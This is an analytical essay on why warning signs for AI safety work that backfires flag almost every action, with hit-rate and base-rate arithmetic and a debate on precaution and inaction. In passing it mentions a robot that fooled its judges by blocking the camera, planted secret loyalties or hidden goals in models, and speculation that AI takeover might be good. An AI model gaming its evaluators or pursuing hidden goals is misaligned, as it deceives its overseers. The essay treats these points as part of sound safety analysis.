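# False alarms and inaction in heuristics for spotting when AI safety work backfires

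## Sign reversals, warning signs and false alarms

AI safety covers research, policy work and philanthropy intended to reduce harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing control of very capable systems. It ranges from technical research on alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developer intends) to lobbying for regulation, making grants and founding companies. People who do this work generally expect it to lower the risk, but some of it may raise the risk instead. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) described four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risks in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but were confident that funders, developers and governments could deal with all four well enough to make the work very beneficial overall.

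Worries of this kind have led to rules of thumb for spotting harmful actions in advance, such as being suspicious of safety research that makes models more capable. A rule like this can fail by missing a harmful action or by ruling out a useful one. In the second case, the useful work does not happen and the risk stays higher than it had to be.

### What counts as a sign reversal

A sign reversal occurs when an action meant to reduce a risk increases it, compared with what would have happened without the action. Let R₁ be the level of risk if the action goes ahead and R₀ the level if it does not. Whoever takes the action expects R₁ − R₀ to be negative, but in a sign reversal it is positive. An action that has no effect on the risk wastes effort but is not a sign reversal, because the difference is zero.

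Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a convenient example. Researchers ask people to rank several outputs of a language model, train a second model to predict the rankings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3. Human raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the new model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as the original (21% against 41%).

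RLHF made the model better aligned and also a better product. A better product earns more money, which the developer can spend on training a more capable system, a path that Guest and colleagues trace for GPT-4. If the faster development adds more risk than the better behaviour removes, work on RLHF has increased risk overall instead of reducing it.

People disagree about whether it did, and much of the disagreement is about R₀, which describes the world without the action, not the world before it. The speed-up in AI development after 2022 settles little by itself, because other laboratories might have built the same method soon afterwards or got similar results from simpler training on good examples. Nobody observes R₀, so any claim that an action reversed, or that it did not, relies on an estimate of what would have happened without the action.

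A thought experiment in *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, illustrates this comparison. A bystander is certain that a rock climber will fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before falling and may die instead of breaking a few bones. The harm from the chalk is the difference between the two falls, so the bystander cannot detect it just by watching her fall. The three philosophers argue that AI safety measures may do harm in the same way, on the premises that some serious failure is certain, that it will be worse the more powerful the AI is at the time, and that safety measures postpone it. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not grow more dangerous over time. The definition of a sign reversal does not depend on the three premises about AI failure.

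### Six warning signs

A warning sign is a feature of a planned action that someone takes as evidence that the sign of its effect may reverse. An action with that feature gets a flag. Anyone can flag a plan in advance, but whether a reversal happened depends on what the action did. Six warning signs matter most here, and there are longer lists, such as *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*.

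Capability spillover occurs when safety work also makes AI systems more capable or speeds their development, as RLHF plainly does. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these effects "capabilities externalities" and gives a reason to expect them from human feedback in particular. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making a model smarter. The paper advises researchers to measure a method's effect on general ability as well as on safety, and shows that work on anomaly detection (recognising unusual inputs or behaviour) can improve safety without much spillover. It is less clear how much spillover adds to overall progress in capabilities. Guest and colleagues suspect that incidental insights from alignment research may add little, because so many people already work on capabilities directly.

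Another worry is reliance on controlling an organisation later, where a plan pays off only if particular people can still steer the organisation years from now. In March 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, under which Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, and especially on the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The value of a board seat came into question in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left.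 OpenAI maintains that the original arrangement survives in substance, and its board chair, Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the non-profit remains in control of the business.

An organisation depends on commercial income or funders when it must keep customers, investors or donors content in order to carry on its work. Even if the same people stay in charge, they may be unable to afford some choices. OpenAI is again the obvious case. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* describes how OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its models, then raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit business. It reached an agreement to restructure a year later.

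The warning sign "ideas that others can co-opt" applies when people with other aims could use the work's techniques or arguments. *Position* (2026) warns that methods for aligning language models can serve censors, though it opposes a halt to alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether alignment work will increase the risk of misuse as a contingent empirical question. Arguments about danger can be co-opted too, because saying that AI could be very dangerous usually involves saying that it could be very powerful, and some listeners will want that power. Guest and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all began, to varying degrees, out of concern about the risks of AI.

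Irreversibility means that nobody can undo the action if it turns out badly. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it later, but one that publishes the model's weights (the numbers set by training, which are all anyone needs to run a copy) cannot recall the copies. By 2023, removing most of the safety training from a model with available weights took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers. Irreversibility differs somewhat from the other warning signs because it affects how long the harm from a sign reversal would last more than how likely the reversal is.

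Finally, safety work can create a false sense of security, so people underestimate a danger and take fewer precautions. They may misjudge a single system. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which made the people judging it think it had succeeded. People may also misjudge AI in general. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, less alarming when it was released in 2023. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft did not. They reason that the chatbot did little damage and made many people aware of the problem, whereas a fix that might not work on stronger systems could have falsely reassured them. Karnofsky similarly said in an October 2025 interview, excerpted in *Quotes*, that when alignment research works,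 people may think the problem is closer to being solved than it is and move on to other things.

These warning signs do not cover every route to a reversal. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very unsafe and very safe systems. A developer will not release a very unsafe system, because an accident would hurt the developer too, and releasing a very safe one does little harm. Between these extremes, release benefits the developer, who bears only part of the harm from a disaster, but leaves society worse off. Alignment work that moves a very unsafe system into this range and no further makes things worse, and it can do so without misleading anyone about the risk. Such work might trigger none of the six warning signs.

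### Counting hits and false alarms

Judging a warning sign requires knowing whether the sign flagged each past action and whether the action's effect reversed. Together, these two facts place each action in one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 20 actions and one warning sign.

| | Reversed | Did not reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9 | 10 |
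| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The six flagged actions that did not reverse are false alarms. The one action that reversed without a flag is a miss. Four measures come out of the table:

- The hit rate is the share of actions that reversed which the warning sign had flagged: 4 of 5, or 80%. Statisticians also call it sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of actions that did not reverse which the warning sign had flagged: 6 of 15, or 40%.
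- Precision is the share of flagged actions that reversed: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- The base rate is the share of all comparable actions that reversed, flagged or not: 5 of 20, or 25%.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. The false-alarm rate is the six false alarms divided by the 15 actions that did not reverse. The share of false flags is the same six divided by the 10 flagged actions, or 60%. Somebody who has just received a flag wants to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. In this table the precision is 40%, so a flag raises the chance of a reversal from 25% to 40%.

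Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the warning sign. With h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate,

precision = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p)).

The table gives a precision of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), which is 40% as before. If only 5% of actions reverse and the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, precision falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.38), a little under 10%, so about nine in ten flags are false. The warning sign still distinguishes the two kinds of action equally well, but there are fewer reversals to detect.

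Even if a warning sign did predict the famous failures, that shows only its hit rate, because the evidence comes entirely from the "Reversed" column. A rule that flagged every action would have predicted all the failures too. Suppose the warning sign had flagged 12 of the 15 actions that did not reverse, instead of 6. It would still have caught 4 of the 5 reversals, and its defenders could cite the same cases. But its precision would be 4 of 16, or 25%, which is the base rate. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate would both be 80% (a likelihood ratio of 1), so a flag would not help a planner predict a reversal. If the sign had flagged none of the 15, every flag would have been right. The record of famous failures would be the same in both cases.

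Even a warning sign's hit rate rests on an unrepresentative sample if it is measured only on famous failures, because the sign may do well on those and badly on obscure actions that also reversed.

Two questions remain about the six warning signs in AI safety. The first is whether they flag nearly everything people in the field do, including actions that do no harm. The second is how anyone could find out, since filling in the table requires a judgement about R₀ for every action and a list of past actions that includes the ones nobody remembers as failures.

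## Why broad warning signs flag almost every action

A set of warning signs can flag nearly every case even if each sign seems reasonable alone. Low back pain is an example. Guidelines tell doctors to check for "red flags", such as night pain or a history of cancer, because in rare cases the pain comes from a fracture, an infection or a tumour. *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (Henschke et al., 2009) followed 1,172 consecutive patients with acute back pain at primary care clinics in Sydney. Clinicians recorded answers to 25 red-flag questions at the first visit, and a 12-month follow-up showed which patients had a serious disease. About 80% of the patients had at least one red flag. Only 11 patients, or 0.9%, had a serious disease, according to HealthDay's *Serious Pathology Uncommon in Low Back Pain Patients*.

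About 938 of the 1,172 patients, or 80%, had a red flag. Even if they included all 11 seriously ill patients, having a flag would raise the chance of serious disease only from 0.9% to 1.2%. Serious disease may be more common elsewhere, and a 2025 scoping review, *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies*, gives a range of 1% to 5% for primary care. At 5%, with 80% of patients still flagged, at most one flagged patient in 16 would be seriously ill. Henschke and colleagues concluded that some of the red flags have very high false-positive rates and little diagnostic value on their own.

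AI safety has no equivalent of the 12-month follow-up, because nobody observes R₀. Even without one, we can see why its warning signs are broad. People ask only whether harm could happen, they apply several signs at once, some signs warn against opposite things, and nearly every long chain of cause and effect has a harmful branch.

### Almost any action could do harm

Someone who checks a plan for capability spillover or a false sense of security often asks only whether the harm could happen, and the answer is nearly always yes. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an October 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, said that in AI "almost anything could have unintended negative side effects". He gave the example of alignment research, where a promising method might draw people away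 from another approach that would have worked. The host, Rob Wiblin, added that a group of people might use better control over AI systems to seize power. Karnofsky even allowed that an AI takeover might turn out to be good, in which case preventing it would be a mistake.

A list of possible harms doesn't show how likely or how large each one is. Suppose two plans are both flagged because they could raise the risk. Plan A has a 5% chance of raising it by one unit and a 50% chance of lowering it by one unit. The expected change is 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45, so plan A lowers the risk on average. Plan B has a 45% chance of raising the risk by three units and a 50% chance of lowering it by one. Its expected change is 1.35 − 0.50 = +0.85, so plan B raises the risk on average.

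The broadest version of the worry about capability spillover deliberately ignores the size of the effect. It holds that almost all ideas and research about AI are potentially harmful once they spread, because far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, so almost any insight helps the larger group more. On this view, even a small push in the wrong direction is wrong, and drawing attention to an idea that is already public can be such a push. If this were true, the base rate of sign reversals in published alignment research would be close to 100%, and nearly every flag would be correct. But the claim that almost every insight helps capabilities more than safety is itself about relative sizes, so it needs evidence about particular insights, which the imbalance in people and money does not provide. For example, an insight into how to detect deception in a model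 may be of little use to someone who only wants a stronger model.

Karnofsky roughly estimated that a given person trying to improve the very long-run future has barely more than a 50% chance of helping, which leaves a high chance of harm. Wiblin was more optimistic about the next 20 to 50 years. He put the odds that work on alignment, interpretability and security helps rather than harms at about 60/40, if it matters at all. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds are more reasonable for narrower goals. At Karnofsky's odds, a warning sign that flagged every action would be right nearly half the time, but only because nearly half of all actions would do harm.

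The field as a whole can have better odds than its individual projects. Karnofsky accepted that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds than 51/49, because a larger sample has less noise. If 10,000 equally important projects each independently had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, the chance that more of them helped than harmed would be about 98%. That chance would be much lower if the projects shared the same mistakes.

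### Several signs flag more than one does

Let f be the share of harmless actions that one warning sign flags, where a harmless action is one that does not reverse. Let k be the number of signs. If the signs are independent and equally broad, a harmless action escapes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The share of harmless actions with at least one flag is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If six independent warning signs each flag 25% of actions, 82% of actions (1 − 0.75⁶) will trigger at least one sign. If each sign flags 10%, the figure is still 47%. By the same calculation, the 25 back-pain questions would each need to flag only about 6% of patients for 80% of patients to trigger at least one.

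Real warning signs are not independent. If they tend to flag the same actions, the share of harmless actions with at least one flag is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, all six signs flag the same 25% of harmless actions, and applying six is no broader than applying one. More realistically, suppose each sign flags 45% of large public actions, such as founding a company, and 5% of small quiet ones, such as writing a private memo. If harmless actions divide equally between the two kinds and the signs are independent within each kind, each sign still flags 25% of them overall, but the share with at least one flag falls from 82% to 62%. If signs instead tend to flag different actions, the share is higher than the formula gives, and four signs at 25% that never overlap flag everything.

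Adding signs also catches more real reversals, so the false-alarm rate alone does not show whether the combination is worse. Suppose 25% of actions reverse, and each of the six signs flags half of those and a quarter of the rest. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group. The table compares three rules a planner could use to flag an action under these assumptions.

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
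|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular sign applies | 50% | 25% | 2.0 | 40% |
| Any of the six applies | 98% | 82% | 1.2 | 29% |
| At least three of the six apply | 66% | 17% | 3.9 | 56% |

A planner who treats any one of the six signs as a warning catches nearly every reversal but learns very little from the warning, because more than four in five harmless actions also show at least one sign. Finding no signs is more informative, since that result is about eleven times as common among harmless actions as among reversals. The planner would learn far more from the same six signs by counting how many apply.

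### Some signs warn against opposite things

Some people think AI will be safer if few organisations build it, and others fear what those few would do with it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a security think tank at Georgetown University, described this conflict in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A few developers can coordinate more easily than many, and are easier to regulate. But if they avoid disaster, a very small group ends up with an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks history gives little reason to trust such groups. Strict safety rules can add to the problem by keeping new competitors out.

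If one warning sign flags actions that centralise power and another flags actions that disperse it, together they flag every action that shifts power at all. Suppose half of all harmless actions centralise power slightly and the other half disperse it slightly. Each sign flags 50% of these actions, and the pair flags 100%. Two independent signs that each flagged 50% would together flag 75%. A planner who uses both signs learns that an action shifts power, but not whether the shift is good or bad.

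To decide that, a planner has to judge which danger is greater. Wiblin noted in the same interview that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. Somebody near the top of that range might accept more concentration to reduce the risk, while somebody near the bottom would think the concentration was the greater danger. They could each drop one of the two warning signs, but they would choose different ones.

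Claims about how dangerous AI is create a similar conflict. Research that makes AI look safe triggers the warning sign about a false sense of security, and research that makes AI look dangerous triggers the one about ideas that others can co-opt.

Toner and Wiblin named work they thought could avoid the trade-off over power. Toner's examples included requiring AI companies to disclose more, building technical expertise in government, strengthening defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and funding basic research into how AI systems work. Wiblin thought methods for detecting hidden goals in a model could help with both dangers, since they might find both a goal that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty that someone had planted.

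Karnofsky's standard would probably flag this work too. He argued that most actions that touch policy move power towards or away from the centre, so their chance of being negative approaches 50%. He added that most AI work affects policy somehow, because policymakers respond to what alignment research finds and how tractable the problem looks. In his view, even giving a government more options is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office to use them. Whether the two signs flag an action therefore depends on how far the planner traces its effects.

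### Long causal chains

A long causal chain has many places where something can go wrong. If an action leads to five further events and each can go two ways, there are 32 possible endings. Someone looking for harm needs to find only one harmful ending, and finding one gets easier with every added step. But any particular ending becomes less likely as the chain grows. If each of the five events has a 30% chance of going the way a harmful ending requires, given the events before it, that ending has a probability of about 0.2%.

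Karnofsky gave an extreme example in his interview of somebody who does excellent safety work but annoys one important person, and half-jokingly wondered whether that might be why everyone dies. He thought other fields face such uncertainty too. Bed nets protect children from malaria, but he expected their effects on all future generations to be close to 50/50 between good and bad as well. He thought AI was somewhat worse than global health in one respect, because whatever somebody attempts, some coalition wants the opposite.

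A short causal chain with a clear mechanism deserves more attention. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that work on some safety problems has low or negative expected value. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise "legible" problems and are unlikely to allow a system's release while these look unsolved. Solving them therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for "illegible" problems, which decision-makers do not understand or notice. On this argument, making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Once decision-makers understand the problem, further work on solving it can have negative value if other illegible problems remain.

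This warning sign is narrower than "could this do harm?" because it exempts work on illegible problems and specifies the step that leads to harm. It would still flag a lot of work, since researchers and funders also recognise legible problems more easily. The argument depends on leaders waiting to release systems until obvious faults are fixed. One commenter doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. If leaders release faulty systems anyway, fixing the faults does little to speed up their release. Wei Dai also acknowledged a counterargument from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that solving legible problems in current models may be a necessary step towards solving less legible ones later.

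### One list applied to four actions

The longer list of ways that AI safety efforts could be net negative, which appeared in June 2026 and has eight entries, shows the effect of these causes. It was written as a collection of downsides worth taking seriously, not as a test that plans should pass, so the table below misuses it, though in a tempting way. The table gives a "yes" wherever a plausible story leads from the action to the harm.

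| Possible harm | Publishing an interpretability paper | Lobbying for audits | Founding an evaluation group | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad regulation, conflict between states, or harmful shifts in power | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Activism that turns people against AI safety | no | yes | no | no |
| Human takeover becomes likelier relative to AI takeover | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A hostile relationship with future AI systems | yes | no | yes | no |
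| Harm to AI systems that have moral status | yes | no | yes | no |
| A false sense of security | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower integrity as the field grows and becomes mainstream | no | yes | yes | no |
| Capability spillover | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

An interpretability paper that explains part of what happens inside a model might help developers build a stronger model, or help the people who control an AI strengthen their control. Audits could impose costs that only the largest companies can afford, and a company that passes one may seem safer than it is. An evaluation group's tests for dangerous abilities can show developers what to improve.

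Doing nothing also raises flags if the warning signs are applied just as loosely. Toner expects power to concentrate without anyone's help if building AI remains so expensive, and officials may take silence from worried experts as reassurance. Most people would not think to check inaction against the list, so it seems to raise fewer flags than it does. This doesn't settle whether inaction is still the safer default.

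Some of these cells are debatable. Changing two of them could leave inaction with no flags, but each of the other three actions has at least six. The totals are also a poor guide to which action is best. The evaluation group has the most flags partly because it does more things than a single paper does. Most of the stories depend on a later decision by someone else, and the table doesn't show how likely that decision is.

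### The claim of paralysis

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 307th claimed in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that the alignment community was "becoming paralyzed" by fear of speeding up AI. Because almost any action can seem to speed up progress, 307th argued, people were avoiding work on AI and even withholding alignment research. The post objected to "individual withdrawal", in which only the people who worry about AI hold back, as distinct from slowdowns through government rules or agreements between companies. It argued that individual withdrawal would slow AI a little, but would also make alignment research worse and leave fewer people in the wider field who take the risk seriously.

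307th also suggested that the warnings persuade people because fear makes them doubt uncertain benefits and readily believe uncertain harms. They dismiss the idea that a respected AI researcher who worries about the risk lends it credibility, but accept that the same researcher's paper will hasten disaster, although both chains of reasoning are speculative. A commenter took the logic further, proposing that worried people quit their jobs and live as hermits, then learn to survive on sunlight in case the local ecosystem was connected to the economy.

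307th's evidence did not fully support the claim of paralysis. It consisted mostly of quotations urging caution, including the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, that it would keep most results private. Some of the other quotations were fairly selective. Nate Soares of MIRI, for instance, supported interpretability research and asked for secrecy where findings could significantly advance capabilities. Quoting prominent people's advice also does not establish how many projects stopped because of it.

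Commenters on Wei Dai's post had a similar disagreement. One said that people are too terrified of advancing capabilities to think about alignment in new and concrete ways, and that this fear had almost certainly slowed progress on neglected ideas more than it had slowed AI. Another thought that the advance of harmful capabilities was the bigger problem, but conceded that an unbiased study of the question would be difficult.

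Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to 307th's *I Would Have Solved Alignment* that people should weigh pros and cons case by case. He agreed with many of the downsides it describes, including the loss when researchers stop sharing information, but objected to treating the alignment community as if it had one opinion. He said someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they are really advocating for safety and whether the job is changing their views. He also said interpretability researchers should decide separately whether to do a piece of research and whether to publish it.

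307th answered that most people would do better to stop worrying about speeding up AI and ask only how to reduce the risk. Byrnes called this a really bad plan, because some actions speed up AI by a negligible amount and bring large benefits, while others speed it up a lot for almost no benefit, and people who ignore the speedup can't tell which is which. For example, he would stay silent about an idea that anyone building human-level AI will have to discover anyway, since he can discuss it freely after somebody else publishes it. He admitted that deciding case by case was stressful and that he would never know whether he had decided correctly, but he preferred it to a blanket policy.

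Byrnes's method directly addresses the first cause of breadth by bringing size and probability back in, but it works only if people can estimate them. *Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh the harms against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative without choosing arbitrarily, and adds that some harms and benefits are still undiscovered. But anyone that pessimistic about estimating effects should also distrust the warning signs, which are supposed to be evidence about the same effects.

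## When a warning is a reason not to act

Byrnes's advice to weigh pros and cons case by case amounts to a simple calculation. Let B be the amount by which an action lowers the risk if it works, H the amount by which it raises the risk if its effect reverses, and p the probability of a reversal. Not acting changes nothing, so its value is zero. Acting has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH, which is above zero when

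p < B / (B + H).

If the harm from a reversal (H) equals the benefit of the action working (B), acting is better as long as the chance of reversal is under 50%. The limit falls to 20% if H is four times B, and to 10% if H is nine times B. By the same formula, somebody who turns down an action with a 5% chance of reversal implies that the harm would be at least 19 times the benefit.

The benefit B and the harm H have to be in the same unit, which people often forget when the stakes are very high. If a reversal could contribute to human extinction, H is enormous, but B is enormous too, because the action may help prevent the same extinction if it works. The ratio between them could therefore be ordinary. To show that H is much larger than B, people need a reason that applies to the harm and not to the benefit.

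Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle*, identifies four circumstances that justify extra caution. One is that missing a real danger would be worse than reacting to a false one, which here means that H is larger than B. Another is a severe and irreversible threat to something irreplaceable. Persson adds that irreversibility depends on what people value. A dam that kills a river's native trout does irreversible harm if the native fish matter for their own sake, but perhaps not if people only want fish to eat, because they can remove the dam and restock the river. Similarly, nobody can recall a published training method, but if the harm is faster AI development, it stops growing once others would have found the method anyway.

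### How much a weak warning changes

A flag matters to the extent that it changes p. The earlier formula for precision is Bayes' rule, which takes the base rate as the starting value of p and gives the new value after a flag.

Suppose 20% of comparable actions backfire, and a broad warning sign has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 80%. Out of 100 actions, the sign flags 18 of the 20 that backfire and 64 of the 80 that don't. So 18 of the 82 flagged actions backfire, or 22%. Of the 18 unflagged actions, 2 backfire, or 11%.

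The likelihood ratio gives the same answer faster. Before the check, the odds of a reversal are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, and multiplying the two gives odds of 0.28, or a probability of 22%. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 10/20, which halves the odds.

The threshold translates each probability into a decision. Acting is better when H/B is less than (1 − p)/p.

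| Result of the check | Chance of reversal | Acting is better if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| No check made | 20% | 4.0 × B |
| Flag | 22% | 3.6 × B |
| No flag | 11% | 8.0 × B |

The check's result changes the decision only if H is between about 3.6 and 8 times B. A planner who thinks H is twice B should act whether or not the check flags the action, and one who thinks H is ten times B should hold back either way. Over most of the range where the result matters, it matters because the absence of a flag justifies acting. For example, a planner who puts H at six times B would hold back without a check, but should act if the check raises no flag. A flag stops someone who would otherwise have acted only if H is between 3.6 and 4 times B.

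If the hit rate stayed the same and the false-alarm rate were 10%, a flag would raise the chance of reversal to 69%, and the absence of a flag would lower that chance to under 3%. The check would then matter whenever H is between about 0.4 and 36 times B.

Treating the weak flag as a veto leads to paralysis. Suppose H is twice B. Taking all 100 actions brings a benefit of 80B and a harm of 40B, for a net gain of 40B. Vetoing the flagged actions leaves only 18, which bring a benefit of 16B and a harm of 4B, for a net gain of 12B. The veto prevents 18 of the 20 reversals, so it looks very successful to anyone who counts only reversals, but it also stops 64 actions that would have helped. If H is five times B, the veto is right, because taking all 100 actions would do a net harm of 20B, while taking only the 18 unflagged ones gains 6B. A planner who uses the flag as a veto is therefore assuming,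 perhaps without realizing it, that H is large relative to B. Using the flag only to pick out plans for a closer look, as in two-stage screening, doesn't require that assumption.

### Precaution against what?

Someone might defend the veto by arguing that safety should come first when an action could contribute to a catastrophe. Environmental lawyers have debated this idea for decades as the precautionary principle. Under its weak versions, the principle is only that a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't excuse failing to guard against serious harm. Under its strongest versions, anyone who proposes an activity that might do substantial harm must first show that it poses no appreciable risk. A veto on every flagged action is close to the strong versions.

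Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak versions of the principle as sensible but rejects the strong ones, because a strong principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", since every option carries risks. A government that requires long testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. When American regulators proposed a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic. A strong principle seemed to require the limit, which was estimated to save from about five to over a hundred lives a year, but the risk from private wells counted against it under the same principle.

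If this is right, it is puzzling that anyone finds the strong principle useful. Sunstein attributes this to people overlooking some of the risks. They feel losses from the status quo more keenly than forgone benefits, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. Something like this last belief could affect judgements about AI safety. Someone who treats AI development without their work as a neutral background will look for danger only in the work. But R₀, the level of risk without the action, may be high and may rise over time.

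Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, takes Sunstein's objection seriously and thinks that several popular replies fail. One reply is to require a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies. That rules out fanciful dangers, but the principle still contradicts itself whenever the side effects of a precaution meet the same standard of evidence. Another reply is to consider only the danger that is salient in the context. Giving antibiotics before surgery then counts as a precaution against infection, and the growth of resistant bacteria is left out. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and significant harm.

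Steel's own answer is that a precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel applies this to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective carbon tax might cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. A principle that guards against catastrophes can therefore recommend the tax without also recommending against it. Manson, reviewing *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that "catastrophe" is too vague for this, because it isn't clear what makes something an economic catastrophe or how to compare one with a health catastrophe.

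The broadest veto in AI safety, "Do nothing that might increase the risk from AI," fails the consistency test. It also counts against doing nothing, because holding back useful safety work might increase the risk too. A narrower veto can pass, such as one against publishing a training trick that could plausibly help somebody build a dangerous system and has no safety use anyone can think of, because the same rule gives no reason to publish it. Most alignment research is harder to judge, because both doing it and not doing it could plausibly contribute to the same catastrophe, and the rule then recommends against both.

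Extreme caution is easy to justify in one kind of case. Steel discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's proposal to choose the option with the least bad worst case when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe and has very minor downsides, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy to teach us much about other cases. Abandoning safety work would not meet the conditions, because it cannot guarantee that AI will cause no catastrophe.

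### Counting harms more heavily than benefits

Another possible defence of inaction is moral. Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone, so perhaps the harm an action does should count for more than the good it does. Steel rejects this defence for government regulators, since a regulation is itself an action and may do harm. But when an individual researcher holds back a paper, that looks like an omission, and if others then build a dangerous system, the researcher seems only to have allowed it.

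With w as the extra weight on harm, acting is better when

p < B / (B + wH).

If the benefit B equals the harm H, counting harms double lowers the highest acceptable probability of harm from 50% to 33%. Karnofsky thinks he more or less has to act at 51/49 odds in favour of helping, but at those odds any weight w on harms above about 1.04 would rule the action out.

MacAskill and Mogensen take this weighting to an extreme conclusion in *The Paralysis Argument* (2019; journal version 2021). They start from the unintended effects of everyday actions, such as driving to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person is born. That person will affect other people's lives, and some of those people will die in car accidents that would not otherwise have happened.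 The trip will also prevent other accidents. The driver has no reason to expect it to cause more deaths than it prevents, or fewer.

If harms and benefits count equally, these unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. They do not cancel if harms count for more. Suppose the trip does one unit of foreseeable good and leads to n units each of unforeseeable harm and benefit. Its weighted value is

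1 + n − wn = 1 − (w − 1)n.

With w at only 1.1 and n at 1,000, the value is −99. Since nearly everything a person does has such effects, the weighting seems to imply that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and present it as a problem for moral theories that give extra weight to doing harm.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue against the obvious reply that nobody is responsible for effects they could not foresee. They say that no single probability cut-off can decide which effects to ignore, because if a risk of killing one person fell just below the cut-off, it would be absurd to ignore an equal risk of killing a million. They also deny that responsibility ends when harm passes through somebody else's free choice. An arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator is involved in the killing even though the dictator orders it. Much of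 the worry about capability spillover also concerns harm that happens only if another developer chooses to use the research. But the dealer knows how the buyer will use the weapons, while a researcher usually doesn't know how others will use the research.

A stronger reply is that the trip makes nobody worse off in expectation. For any particular person, it is as likely to prevent an accident as to cause one, so nobody has grounds to object in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the case of a town that considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. They think it would be wrong to use the ambulance, even though it may make every resident safer. Their response depends heavily on that intuition, and a reader who thinks the town may use the ambulance can reject the Paralysis Argument at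 this point.

Their preferred reply is that the argument compares a small foreseeable benefit with very large long-run effects, so it does not rule out actions that aim at the long-run future, where the intended benefit is also very large. Their examples are preventing engineered pandemics and mitigating climate change, and work to prevent an AI catastrophe has the same aim. Such work is not automatically permissible, because the intended benefit still has to exceed the weighted harm, but a planner cannot assume in advance that the harm is bigger.

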